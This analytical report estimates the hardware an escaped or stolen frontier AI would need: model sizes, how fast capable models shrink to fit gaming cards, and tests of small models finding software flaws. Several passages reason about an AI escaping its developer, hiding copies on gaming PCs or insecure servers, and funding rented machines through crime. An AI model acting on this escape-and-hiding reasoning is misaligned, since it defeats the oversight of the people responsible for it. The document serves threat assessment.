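At one token a second, a model takes nearly 12 days to write a million tokens. That is a serious handicap for models that rely on long chains of reasoning. In the coding test that Mistral cites, leading open-weight models used millions of tokens per task, although much of that was presumably text they read, which is faster than writing.

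Petals, an early system from 2022 for pooling volunteers' graphics cards, achieved about this speed. It ran BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, at roughly one step a second. Exo, the homebrew cluster software that Clark described, uses a similar idea, but its users can put all the machines in one place. A hop on a home network may take a millisecond, so 20 hops would take 20 milliseconds and the network would allow up to 50 tokens a second. Computers in one garage are therefore a much better host than the same computers spread across twenty homes.

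To reduce the handicap, a small model on the first computer can guess the next several tokens, and the large model can then check them all in one pass. If it accepts four on average, the speed rises to four tokens a second. The computers can also work on many conversations at once, which keeps them all busy and increases the total output but leaves each conversation slow. Such a network might suit an AI writing thousands of fraudulent messages within a week, but it would be much less useful against a security team responding minute by minute. The AI would also need replacement computers whenever people turned theirs off.

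### How large the closed models are

The biggest uncertainty in the calculation is the number of parameters in frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish this number for their models, so outsiders have to infer it.

Price and speed give one clue to a model's size, since larger models cost more to run and generate text more slowly. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti found in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* that, among models of known size, those with more parameters tend to have higher input prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used price and speed to guess that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and warned that the guesses could easily be off by a factor of two. Both models date from 2024, and estimates for recent ones are much higher.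 It is also hard to tell how much of a price reflects the model's size and how much reflects the developer's profit margin.

In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), who used to work on Microsoft's AI training clusters, estimates a model's hardware needs from its price. The very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. Lockwood assumes that GPT-4o fit on one eight-chip server and that the profit margins were similar, so one copy of the larger model would have needed 15 servers, or 120 chips. This figure is rough, because a high price can also reflect slow output or a lack of customers. OpenAI withdrew the model within months, according to Lockwood because it was too expensive to run for what it could do. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to make models that need less hardware, which also makes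 them easier for other people to run.

Li tries to estimate model size without using prices, by testing how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it must have stored the year to answer correctly, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Li put 1,400 such questions to 93 open-weight models of known size and found that the score rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. He then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The estimates are about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90% range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and about 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (90% range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

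Those ranges need to be wide because the method behind them is still unreliable. An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* then found that Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, which made small models look better than they were, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, a figure the critics don't trust either. Li conceded that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

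One result did hold up in the critics' tests. Models recall obscure facts no better than models of the same size did in 2023, even though they reason much better. So abilities that depend on many facts may be slower to fit into smaller models, though an AI with internet access could look up many of those facts.

Li's method can also be checked against figures from Elon Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports his statement that xAI's Grok 5 has 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That makes the older two about 3 trillion each, reasonably close to the 2 trillion or so that Li's method gives. The method does badly with models that refuse to answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, which Li treats as a lower bound.

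Another approach infers a model's size from the machines that serve it. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* reasons that OpenAI probably designed the model code-named Spud for racks with 14 or 20 TB of memory, which suggests 6 to 7 trillion parameters. Applied to Google's chips, the same reasoning gives about 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* checks the 10 trillion figure against the price of Mythos 5, assuming 1.3 trillion active parameters, and gets a believable gross margin of 83–89%. Other sizes would also fit a margin in that range, so these estimates are informed guesses.

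The table converts the published sizes and the estimates into hardware, counting only the weights.

| Model | Total parameters | Source of the figure | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | Published by Mistral | 525 GB | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.1–11.2 trillion | Li, from factual recall | 550 GB–5.6 TB | 7–70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5–15.1 trillion | Li, from factual recall | 750 GB–7.6 TB | 10–95 |
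| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Musk | 3 TB | 38 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 10 trillion | Forum guess | 5 TB | 63 |

Newer servers can hold a model on fewer chips. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have about 1.5 TB of memory in total, enough for 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits with plenty left for working memory. A rack with 20 TB could hold any model in the table. So the tenfold uncertainty about the size of closed models mostly affects whether one copy needs a single server or a full rack. By any of these estimates, a copy would be too large for a gaming card but would not need a whole data center. The newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2, may be larger, but a model would have to be many times larger than these estimates to need a data center.

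### Agent-2 and the world's chips

One can also estimate the hardware each copy needs without knowing the number of parameters. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that might be able to escape. In an online discussion of the scenario, someone objected that such an expensive model could copy itself to only a few servers, whose administrators would surely notice. The reply was that OpenBrain owns about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run something like a million copies at once. One copy would therefore need about a ten-millionth of the world's AI chips.

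Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* includes an estimate that about 12 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. A ten-millionth of that is roughly one H100. The scenario is set later, when there are more chips, so the same fraction would be a somewhat larger machine.

But dividing all of a company's chips by all of its copies gives the average share per copy, and a copy running alone needs more than that. In Finn's example, two H100s handle 64 conversations, or a thirty-second of a chip each, but a single conversation would need most of an H100 to hold the weights. An H100 can hold at most 160 billion parameters at 4 bits. If Agent-2 were the size of Mistral Large 4, its first copy outside the company would need about eight chips.

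The person who made the estimate was sure that Agent-2 couldn't run on personal computers but thought there were many suitable servers, including academic clusters and hobby projects. Agent-2 could break into only the least secure 0.1% of them, or rent machines with the proceeds of crime. Requiring eight chips for the first copy rules out the smallest of these servers, but many universities and ordinary companies have servers of that size.

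## Measuring what dispersed hardware can run, and projecting it

An eight-chip server can run a trillion-parameter model, but far more people own a gaming PC than a server. The consumer lag measures how far gaming PCs are behind the frontier.

### What one gaming card can run

Epoch AI measured this lag in August 2025. It found that a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run a model about as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

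The researchers first estimated how large a model would fit in each GPU's memory. They assumed 4-bit quantization, which takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter including the scaling factors, and set aside room for 8,000 tokens of text and for the software. This left space for about 28 billion parameters on a 24 GB RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on a 32 GB RTX 5090. They then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models within these limits and another through the scores of the best models of any size. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

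| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes on which of two answers is better | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of December 2024, had scored 75%.

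The lag that matters for judging danger is probably longer than these figures. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. LM Arena, which is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions, gives the longest lag. The published scores probably come mostly from uncompressed models, whereas the size limits assume 4-bit copies. None of the four measures tests whether a model can pursue a goal for weeks.

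The lag between small and frontier models isn't constant either. On LM Arena, small models were gaining 125 rating points a year and frontier models 80. Both trends can't continue for long, because within about two years the best small model would overtake the best model of any size, which is impossible by definition.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work through the end of October 2026, includes no newer study of gaming cards, but Epoch AI's other data allow a rough check. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as a 35-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an RTX 5090. It scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the frontier reached that level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, so the lag was about 11 months.

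That is near the top of the 2025 range, but it doesn't show that the lag has grown. The uncertainty range for the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, and frontier scores take about nine months to rise by 10 points.

### What anyone can download

Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models of any size trail the frontier. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, slightly more than the three months it had found in October 2025.

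The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the world's best model wasn't significantly better. If they had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months. The average gap of 8 ECI points suggests a lag of about seven months, since the frontier rises by 14 points a year. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models.

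The open-weight lag is the time until someone with a suitable server can download a model as good as today's best, while the consumer lag is the time until a model that good will run on a gaming PC. The four-month figure doesn't apply to home computers, because the leading open-weight models are so large that they need a server.

Neither lag protects against theft. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights has the model that day, and so does an AI that copies itself out of its developer's data center. The open-weight lag is irrelevant to both. They still need a machine large enough to run the model, and the consumer lag matters only if they want to move to smaller machines later.

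Models that fit on a gaming card seem to score only slightly lower on the ECI than models that need a server. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, scores 148.2. That is 3.3 points more than Qwen 3.5 Flash, which came out a month later and is about thirty times smaller. The gap equals about three months of frontier progress. It would be remarkably small for such a difference in size, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and small models probably benefit more from tuning to benchmarks.

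The open-weight lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI found a lag of 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photos. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 months on narrow cyber tasks and 7 months on longer ones, so the lag may grow with task length.

### How much dispersed hardware there is

Nvidia doesn't publish how many gaming cards of each model it has sold, so the number with at least 24 GB of memory is uncertain. An RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's peak computing speed, so if people own 5 million such cards, and they are as fast as a 4090, they would equal roughly 800,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the 12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running at the end of 2025. The share would be 3% with 2 million cards and 28% with 20 million.

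The percentage is probably falling. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says that the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips doubles every 10 months. If the number of gaming cards stayed the same, the percentage would fall from 7% to 3% in a year.

The percentage hardly matters for hiding a single copy, though, because five million cards provide millions of possible hiding places, without the cooling towers that make data centers easy to spot. The share of computing power matters more to an AI that needs a huge number of copies or has to compete with AIs in data centers.

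Epoch AI also says that models able to run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people. This overstates access, because its finding is about a graphics card that costs more than most whole PCs. An ordinary laptop can only run a much smaller model, which must lag further behind frontier models.

Apple's computers are another candidate because their graphics processors share the main memory, so they can hold larger models than a typical gaming card. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, shows that the processing power and memory bandwidth of MacBooks have been rising. US export controls don't cover MacBooks.

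Servers outside the big data centers are much rarer than gaming PCs, but each can run a much better model. If 1% of the world's AI computing power were in eight-chip servers at universities and ordinary companies, there would be about 15,000 of these servers, still too many for the authorities to inspect quickly if an AI were hiding on some of them.

### How fast models shrink

Memory on gaming cards has grown slowly. The RTX 4090 came out in late 2022 with 24 GB, and the RTX 5090 in early 2025 with 32 GB, an increase of about 13% a year. Almost all the change in what a card can do comes from better small models.

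Puri downloaded the results of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions. The model size needed for an average of 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year. He found similar trends for each test.

This is a lot of data, but it has weaknesses as a guide to dangerous models. A score of 35% is modest, given that the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. The results are also old, since the leaderboard closed in February 2025 and the paper is from January 2026. Puri takes all the models that score above 35% and tracks the size that a quarter of them fall below, rather than the size of the smallest one. If hobbyists upload hundreds of variants of one good small model, that size drops even though nobody has made a smaller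 model that performs as well. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the same trend in a different way. They define a model's *capability density* as:

*density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has*

If a 2-billion-parameter model scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 4. The reference models must share one recipe so that they differ only in size. The researchers trained six small ones, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and measured how their errors on the test answers fell as size increased. They then used existing open models to find the score that corresponds to each level of error. Together, these two relationships convert any score into a reference size.

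Among 29 open models released since 2023, the highest density (capability per parameter) doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly twelvefold a year. MiniCPM, for example, has 2.4 billion parameters and did at least as well as Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. Some of the researchers who measured this trend work at ModelBest, which develops MiniCPM.

The twelvefold rate is close to Puri's tenfold rate. But the largest reference model has fewer than a billion parameters, so the reference sizes for bigger models are extrapolations. Xiao and colleagues also note that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

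The rate also can't have applied to a fixed level of ability for long. Li uses the densing law to explain why a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tests. That is a tenfold reduction in size over three years, or about 2.2x a year. At the rate he quotes, a doubling every 3.5 months, the size would have fallen more than a thousandfold, to under 60 million parameters, and no model that small comes close to the same performance.

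Other comparisons give much faster rates. In August 2025 Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4 had scored 31% in June 2023, and Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. If that figure is right, the parameter count fell more than 400-fold in about two years while the score improved. However, the small model surely stores far fewer facts than GPT-4 did.

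Li bases his criticism of the densing law on this difference between reasoning and knowledge. He argues that better training can pack more reasoning into each parameter, because reasoning follows general rules that a model can learn compactly. Obscure facts can be compressed much less. Even if a model can guess that a bridge was built between 1500 and 2025, it needs about 9 more bits to store the exact year.

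His results on obscure-fact questions support this. Across 100 open models with known release dates, the score at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He calculates that the densing law predicts a rise of 1.29 percentage points a month. But this doesn't refute the law for the benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used, most of which test reasoning, mathematics or programming.

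Xiao and colleagues found that the usual ways of compressing an existing model, such as deleting its less useful parameters, generally produced models with lower density (capability per parameter) than the original. The gains in density came from training new models. An escaped AI therefore can't assume it could shrink itself to fit on a gaming card. It might have to wait for someone to train a better small model, or obtain the hardware to train one.

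Training an existing small model on a larger model's answers takes less compute. DeepSeek did this with Qwen2.5 32B, using answers written by its own much larger R1 model. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's data, up from 47%, with no extra parameters. An AI could use the same method to pass on some of its abilities, though the small model would not be a copy of it and might not share its goals.

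### Projecting the date

If the memory needed for a given level of capability falls by the same factor each year, the time until it fits on a smaller machine is:

*years = ln(shrinkage needed) ÷ ln(yearly shrinkage)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take 525 GB, so a model of the same quality would have to be about 16 times smaller to fit a 32 GB card. If the size needed for that quality shrinks 10x a year, this takes ln 16 ÷ ln 10 = 2.8 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.2 years. At 3x a year, it takes ln 16 ÷ ln 3 = 2.8 ÷ 1.1, or about 2.5 years.

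The 10x rate is close to the measurements by Puri and by Xiao and colleagues. The 3x rate is lower to allow for tuning to benchmarks and for abilities that are harder to compress, but it is still faster than the 2.2x implied by Li's example. The table applies both rates to Mistral Large 4 and to a 5 TB model, which is forum commenters' guess at the size of Claude Mythos 5 at 4 bits.

| Starting size | Target machine | Shrinkage needed | Years at 10x | Years at 3x |
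|---|---|---|---|---|
| 525 GB | One 32 GB gaming card | 16x | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 TB | One eight-chip server with 640 GB | 8x | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 TB | One 32 GB gaming card | 156x | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The calculation counts only the weights. With Epoch AI's allowance for working memory and software, a 32 GB card has about 23 GB left for the weights, which adds two months to the wait at 10x and nearly four at 3x. Growth in card memory shortens the wait by a similar amount or less.

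Practitioners make similar forecasts. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk about running AI on one's own computer, Osman (2026) expects a model running on a single RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. If GLM-5.2 takes about as much memory as Mistral Large 4, he is assuming that the memory needed for a given level of capability shrinks by around 6.5x a year.

The last row of the table seems to contradict the consumer lag: small models catch up with the frontier in under a year, but a 5 TB model would take more than two years even at the fast rate. This is probably partly because frontier models used to be smaller. Epoch AI guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had about 400 billion parameters. Shrinking a model of that size to the 40 billion parameters that fit on an RTX 5090 takes a tenfold reduction, or one year at 10x per year. Starting from 4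 trillion parameters, it takes a hundredfold reduction, or two years.

So the consumer lag may lengthen as frontier models grow, which would help people who rely on data-center concentration. But a larger model isn't always proportionally better, and a small model only has to match the larger one's capabilities. If developers trained a frontier model inefficiently, others may match it with a far smaller one very soon. Xiao and colleagues' example of MiniCPM and Mistral 7B is little evidence either way, because both models are small.

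### Rates that measure something else

The formula uses the rate at which models of a given capability shrink. People often substitute the rate at which the training compute they require falls, because it is easier to find. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Other estimates range from about 3x to about 60x, partly because they cover different years and compare different models. It would be a mistake to put 60x into the formula and conclude that Mistral Large 4's capability would fit on a gaming card in eight months, because that figure measures training compute rather than model size.

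Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. If a developer halves a model's size and trains it on twice as much text, training takes the same compute but the model needs half the memory. If the developer instead keeps the size and finds better text, so that the model learns as much from half as many tokens, training compute halves and memory stays the same. The compute needed for training and the memory needed to run the model can therefore fall at very different rates, and either can fall faster.

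Developers have been moving toward small models trained on more text. Epoch AI reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1x a year since 2022. A low training cost matters for the related question of how many groups could afford to make a dangerous model.

Falling prices also don't show how fast models are shrinking. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 5x to 10x a year. Some of the decline comes from cheaper chips and from competition and other economic forces, none of which make a model smaller. A developer can also cut the price by using fewer of a model's parameters for each token, but the full set of weights still has to be stored.

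### What could stop the shrinkage

The need to store knowledge is the clearest obstacle. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database.

A small model can look such facts up instead, and Li cites work showing that this succeeds where models' own memory fails. Lookup may work less well for expertise, since a virologist notices that a result is odd because she remembers hundreds of others, and she couldn't search for a connection that hadn't occurred to her. If scientific judgment depends on a large store of half-remembered facts, an AI at von Neumann's level may need many more parameters than a model that passes science exams.

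Another limit is the amount of text available for training. Epoch AI says recent models have used 20 times as much data per parameter as researchers considered optimal in 2022. More training keeps improving a small model, but each doubling helps less, and good text is finite. AI-written text may extend the supply, as it did when DeepSeek trained the Qwen model.

Small models also make up for their size by reasoning at length before answering, and learning to do this produced much of the improvement in that Qwen model. According to Epoch AI, the average output of reasoning models was growing 5x a year and could reach 20,000 tokens. An RTX 4090 can run a 27-billion-parameter model at a theoretical maximum of 74 tokens a second, so an output of that length would take four and a half minutes, or over 20 minutes at a fifth of that speed. That delay is acceptable when an AI is planning for next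 month, but too long when a security team is removing it from a network.

Models with few active parameters reduce the delay. One that uses 3 billion parameters per token could generate up to about 600 tokens a second on the same card. However, such models are less capable than dense models of the same total size.

Long outputs also leave less memory for the weights. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens need about 15 GB of working memory, compared with 6 or 7 GB for 8,000. The longer output would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can run from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion, and the largest an RTX 4090 can run from 28 billion to 11 billion. These figures are probably too pessimistic for recent models, because Epoch AI assumes more than twice as much working memory per token as Llama-3.1-70B uses.

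Finally, the consumer lag depends on companies continuing to give small models away. All the models in Epoch AI's study reached gaming PCs because a developer chose to publish the weights. If developers or governments decided that the next generation was too dangerous to release, small models might keep improving inside companies while the ones on people's PCs fell further behind. An escaped AI, or a thief, would then have to steal even a small model, though a file of about 20 GB is much easier to smuggle out than one of several terabytes.

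## Testing whether small models have dangerous capabilities

Estimates of the consumer lag compare models by their exam scores and by people's votes on their answers. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card could do well on both and still be unable to survive or seize power. To find out whether it can, researchers have to test it on those tasks, or on the closest versions they can safely build.

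Several groups tested small models for dangerous capabilities in 2026. Most tested hacking, because a model can attack isolated machines without hurting anyone. Some groups claimed in their headlines that models small enough for a home computer could do what the best model in the world had just done, while others claimed that even rival frontier models couldn't. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much of the task each test left to the model.

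### What a fair test needs

Breaking into a computer through an unreported flaw takes several steps. The attacker must find a few suspicious places in millions of lines of code, recognize the flaw, check that an outsider can reach it, and write a program that exploits it. A model may be good at one step and hopeless at the next. If a task has five steps and a model manages each one half the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time. A fair test therefore covers the whole task, because a test of one step is evidence about that step alone.

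Hints are a related problem. The question "Does this function handle very large numbers safely?" reveals most of the answer, and even "Find the flaw in this function" reveals that there is one. A model may also have memorized a published flaw from its training data. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason Anthropic now tests its models on previously unknown flaws.

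A test must also count false alarms, because a model that calls all code dangerous will find every flaw. What a user cares about is:

*share of alarms that are real = real flaws found ÷ (real flaws found + false alarms)*

The core of the FreeBSD operating system has about 35,000 files. Suppose that 20 of them contain a serious flaw, and that a model spots 18 of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the other files. It raises about 3,500 false alarms, and only one alarm in 195 is real, so the list isn't worth reading. If the model wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other files, it still spots the same 18, but a third of its alarms are real, which makes the list worth reading.

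Finally, a frontier model has to take the same test with the same files, tools and number of attempts. The number of attempts matters a lot for small models because they are cheap to run again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds a third of the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 70% of the time. But extra attempts only help if there is a way to tell successes from failures. Running the program is often enough, because a crash confirms that the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues say such checks helped ensure that all 112 flaws Claude Opus 4.6 reported to the Firefox developers were genuine.

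### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to a group of partners, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Mythos, in effect, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. A model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and separate copies then each searched one file.

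Two of the flaws became famous. Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and built an attack that gave an outsider full control of the machine. It also found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

If only frontier models could find such flaws, the ability would be confined to large sites until smaller models caught up. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, argued that they already had. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort reports giving the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw to eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight. The function copies data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that the data fits.

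All eight models detected the flaw. One was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active. Its weights take about 11 GB at 4 bits, so they fit easily on a gaming graphics card. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, months before the flaw became public, so the answer can't have been in its training data.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. It depends on what happens when a number gets so large that it wraps around, like an old car's odometer. GPT-OSS-120b, which is six times as large as GPT-OSS-20b, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the correct repair. Kimi K2, a much larger open-weight model, got most of the way, and the other six models missed essential parts. One of those six, Qwen3 32B, had done very well on the FreeBSD flaw but declared the OpenBSD code secure. On a third test, a short program that looks unsafe but isn't, GPT-OSS-20b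 was right while GPT-OSS-120b and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong. Fort concludes that models have no stable ranking for security work, and that size is a poor guide to how well they do it.

A reader later gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model reported a flaw in that too. In response, Fort tested six models on the repaired code, three times each. The models raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. This greatly weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because some of the models may have been reacting to code that looked risky or to a prompt that led them to expect a flaw.

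### Finding the right code

Critics also objected that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models. A commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw, rather than finding one in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged in his own caveats that he gave the models the right function and background information, as well as a hint about numbers wrapping around for the OpenBSD flaw. He therefore described the results as an upper bound on what the models would do unaided.

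Semgrep, a rival company, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). For each of two flaws, it gave five models the whole file and eight attempts to find the vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were frontier models at the time, and Semgrep counts the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source. None of the five gave a fully correct account of either flaw. When Semgrep narrowed the FreeBSD test to the vulnerable function, all three frontier models identified the problem in every attempt, and Qwen did so in seven of eight.

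So finding the right code was much harder than judging it. But Semgrep's test is weak evidence that small models are worse, because the large ones failed too. Semgrep also didn't run Mythos under the same conditions. Mythos had found the OpenBSD flaw during about a thousand runs, which cost nearly $20,000 in total, and it could run the program to check its guesses. Eight attempts with a simple prompt are a weak comparison, even though most of those thousand runs presumably looked at other files.

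The harness seems to account for a good part of the difference. Vidoc, another security company, tried to reproduce Mythos's findings with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, using a workflow that splits the code into chunks for review. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 missed the same flaw in all eight attempts. Testing a bare model can therefore badly underestimate what the model can do in a better harness, and that applies to small models too.

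AISLE responded by building such a program. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner that sends every file through the same three stages. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. The model then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and discards those that don't hold up.

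Given the full 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs, GPT-OSS-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. On the repaired file, the six models Fort tested did not report this flaw in 17 of 18 runs. This test provides much better evidence than the first. The models received no hint about the flaw, although the prompts described common kinds of flaw, and the review stage removed most of the false alarms about the repaired code.

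Fort then scanned the whole core of FreeBSD in about ten hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the review stage. He examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with help from coding assistants and found several real bugs that nobody had reported. One had probably been there for 26 years, though the FreeBSD team was still assessing how serious it was. This work, a scan of OpenBSD and the benchmark tests cost less than $100 in total.

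The full scans used GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in its line, but OpenAI keeps its weights private and hasn't said how many parameters it has. The scans therefore don't prove that a gaming PC could have done the work. It is plausible, though, because GPT-OSS-20b also found the 26-year-old bug in three of three runs when Fort gave it the right file. Fort doesn't report rediscovering the harder OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found.

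The independent researcher clearbluejar came closer to testing a home computer. *System Over Model, Tested* describes running AISLE's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, each of which fits on one consumer graphics card. Both seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma picked out the right function but cited a safety check that wasn't there. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw in one of three review rounds, but the other two overruled that result.

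Both misses were partly bad luck. When the researcher rescanned the critical file, Gemma found the flaw in 17 of 17 runs, five of them with a copy compressed to 4 bits on a local machine. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the review stage in 11 of 14 repeats. This is some of the best evidence that a model on a gaming graphics card can recognize a serious flaw without hints. But the researcher knew which file to rescan. Someone who didn't would have to rescan all 50 and collect new false alarms each time.

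False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first run passed 30 findings as valid, but when the researcher checked them by hand, only one was real, and it was an unrelated bug. The researcher then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This check cut the list from 30 to 5 and kept the FreeBSD flaw when the researcher added that flaw. Neither this researcher nor Fort let the small models run the code and watch for crashes, which might have removed many of the remaining false alarms.

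Mythos also raises false alarms, though it is hard to say how many. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside experts reviewed 1,900 of Mythos's 23,019 suspected flaws and confirmed 91% of those reviewed. But Anthropic has the model filter its own reports, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that nobody outside the company knows the false-alarm rate before filtering. The difference between that 91% and Gemma's one in 30 therefore partly reflects how the findings were filtered.

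The order can reverse on narrower tasks. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* compares how well models find flaws that let one user of a website see another user's records. An open-weight model that people can host themselves found more of these flaws than Mythos, and a larger share of its reports were correct. However, Semgrep scored Mythos differently and had set it up to look for many kinds of flaw.

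### Building a working attack

The gap between Mythos and older models is much wider when they have to build an attack. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. Mythos succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The researchers also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs. Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, while Mythos did so on ten separate targets. Since Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026, almost always failed, the small models of that spring would very probably have failed too, although Anthropic didn't test them.

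AISLE asked the models it tested how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but didn't have them carry out the attack. Mythos's attack needed over 1,000 bytes, but the flaw admits only about 304 at a time, so Mythos split the attack over 15 network requests. None of the smaller models proposed this. Some suggested other ways around the limit, which Fort finds promising, but he didn't test whether they would work.

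In a later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws, but explicitly doesn't claim that it matches Mythos at writing attacks. His best evidence comes from public records, so it doesn't depend on AISLE's own word. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 23 previously unknown flaws in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026, and AISLE had found 20 of them. But AISLE found them with its whole product, which includes years of security expertise and models that the article doesn't identify, so they aren't evidence about what a 20-billion-parameter model can do by itself.

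AISLE sells the system, so it has an interest in its slogan that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep and Vidoc also sell security products, and Anthropic sells Mythos. The test results are more useful than the companies' slogans, particularly where a company published results that weakened its own case, as Fort did with the repaired code.

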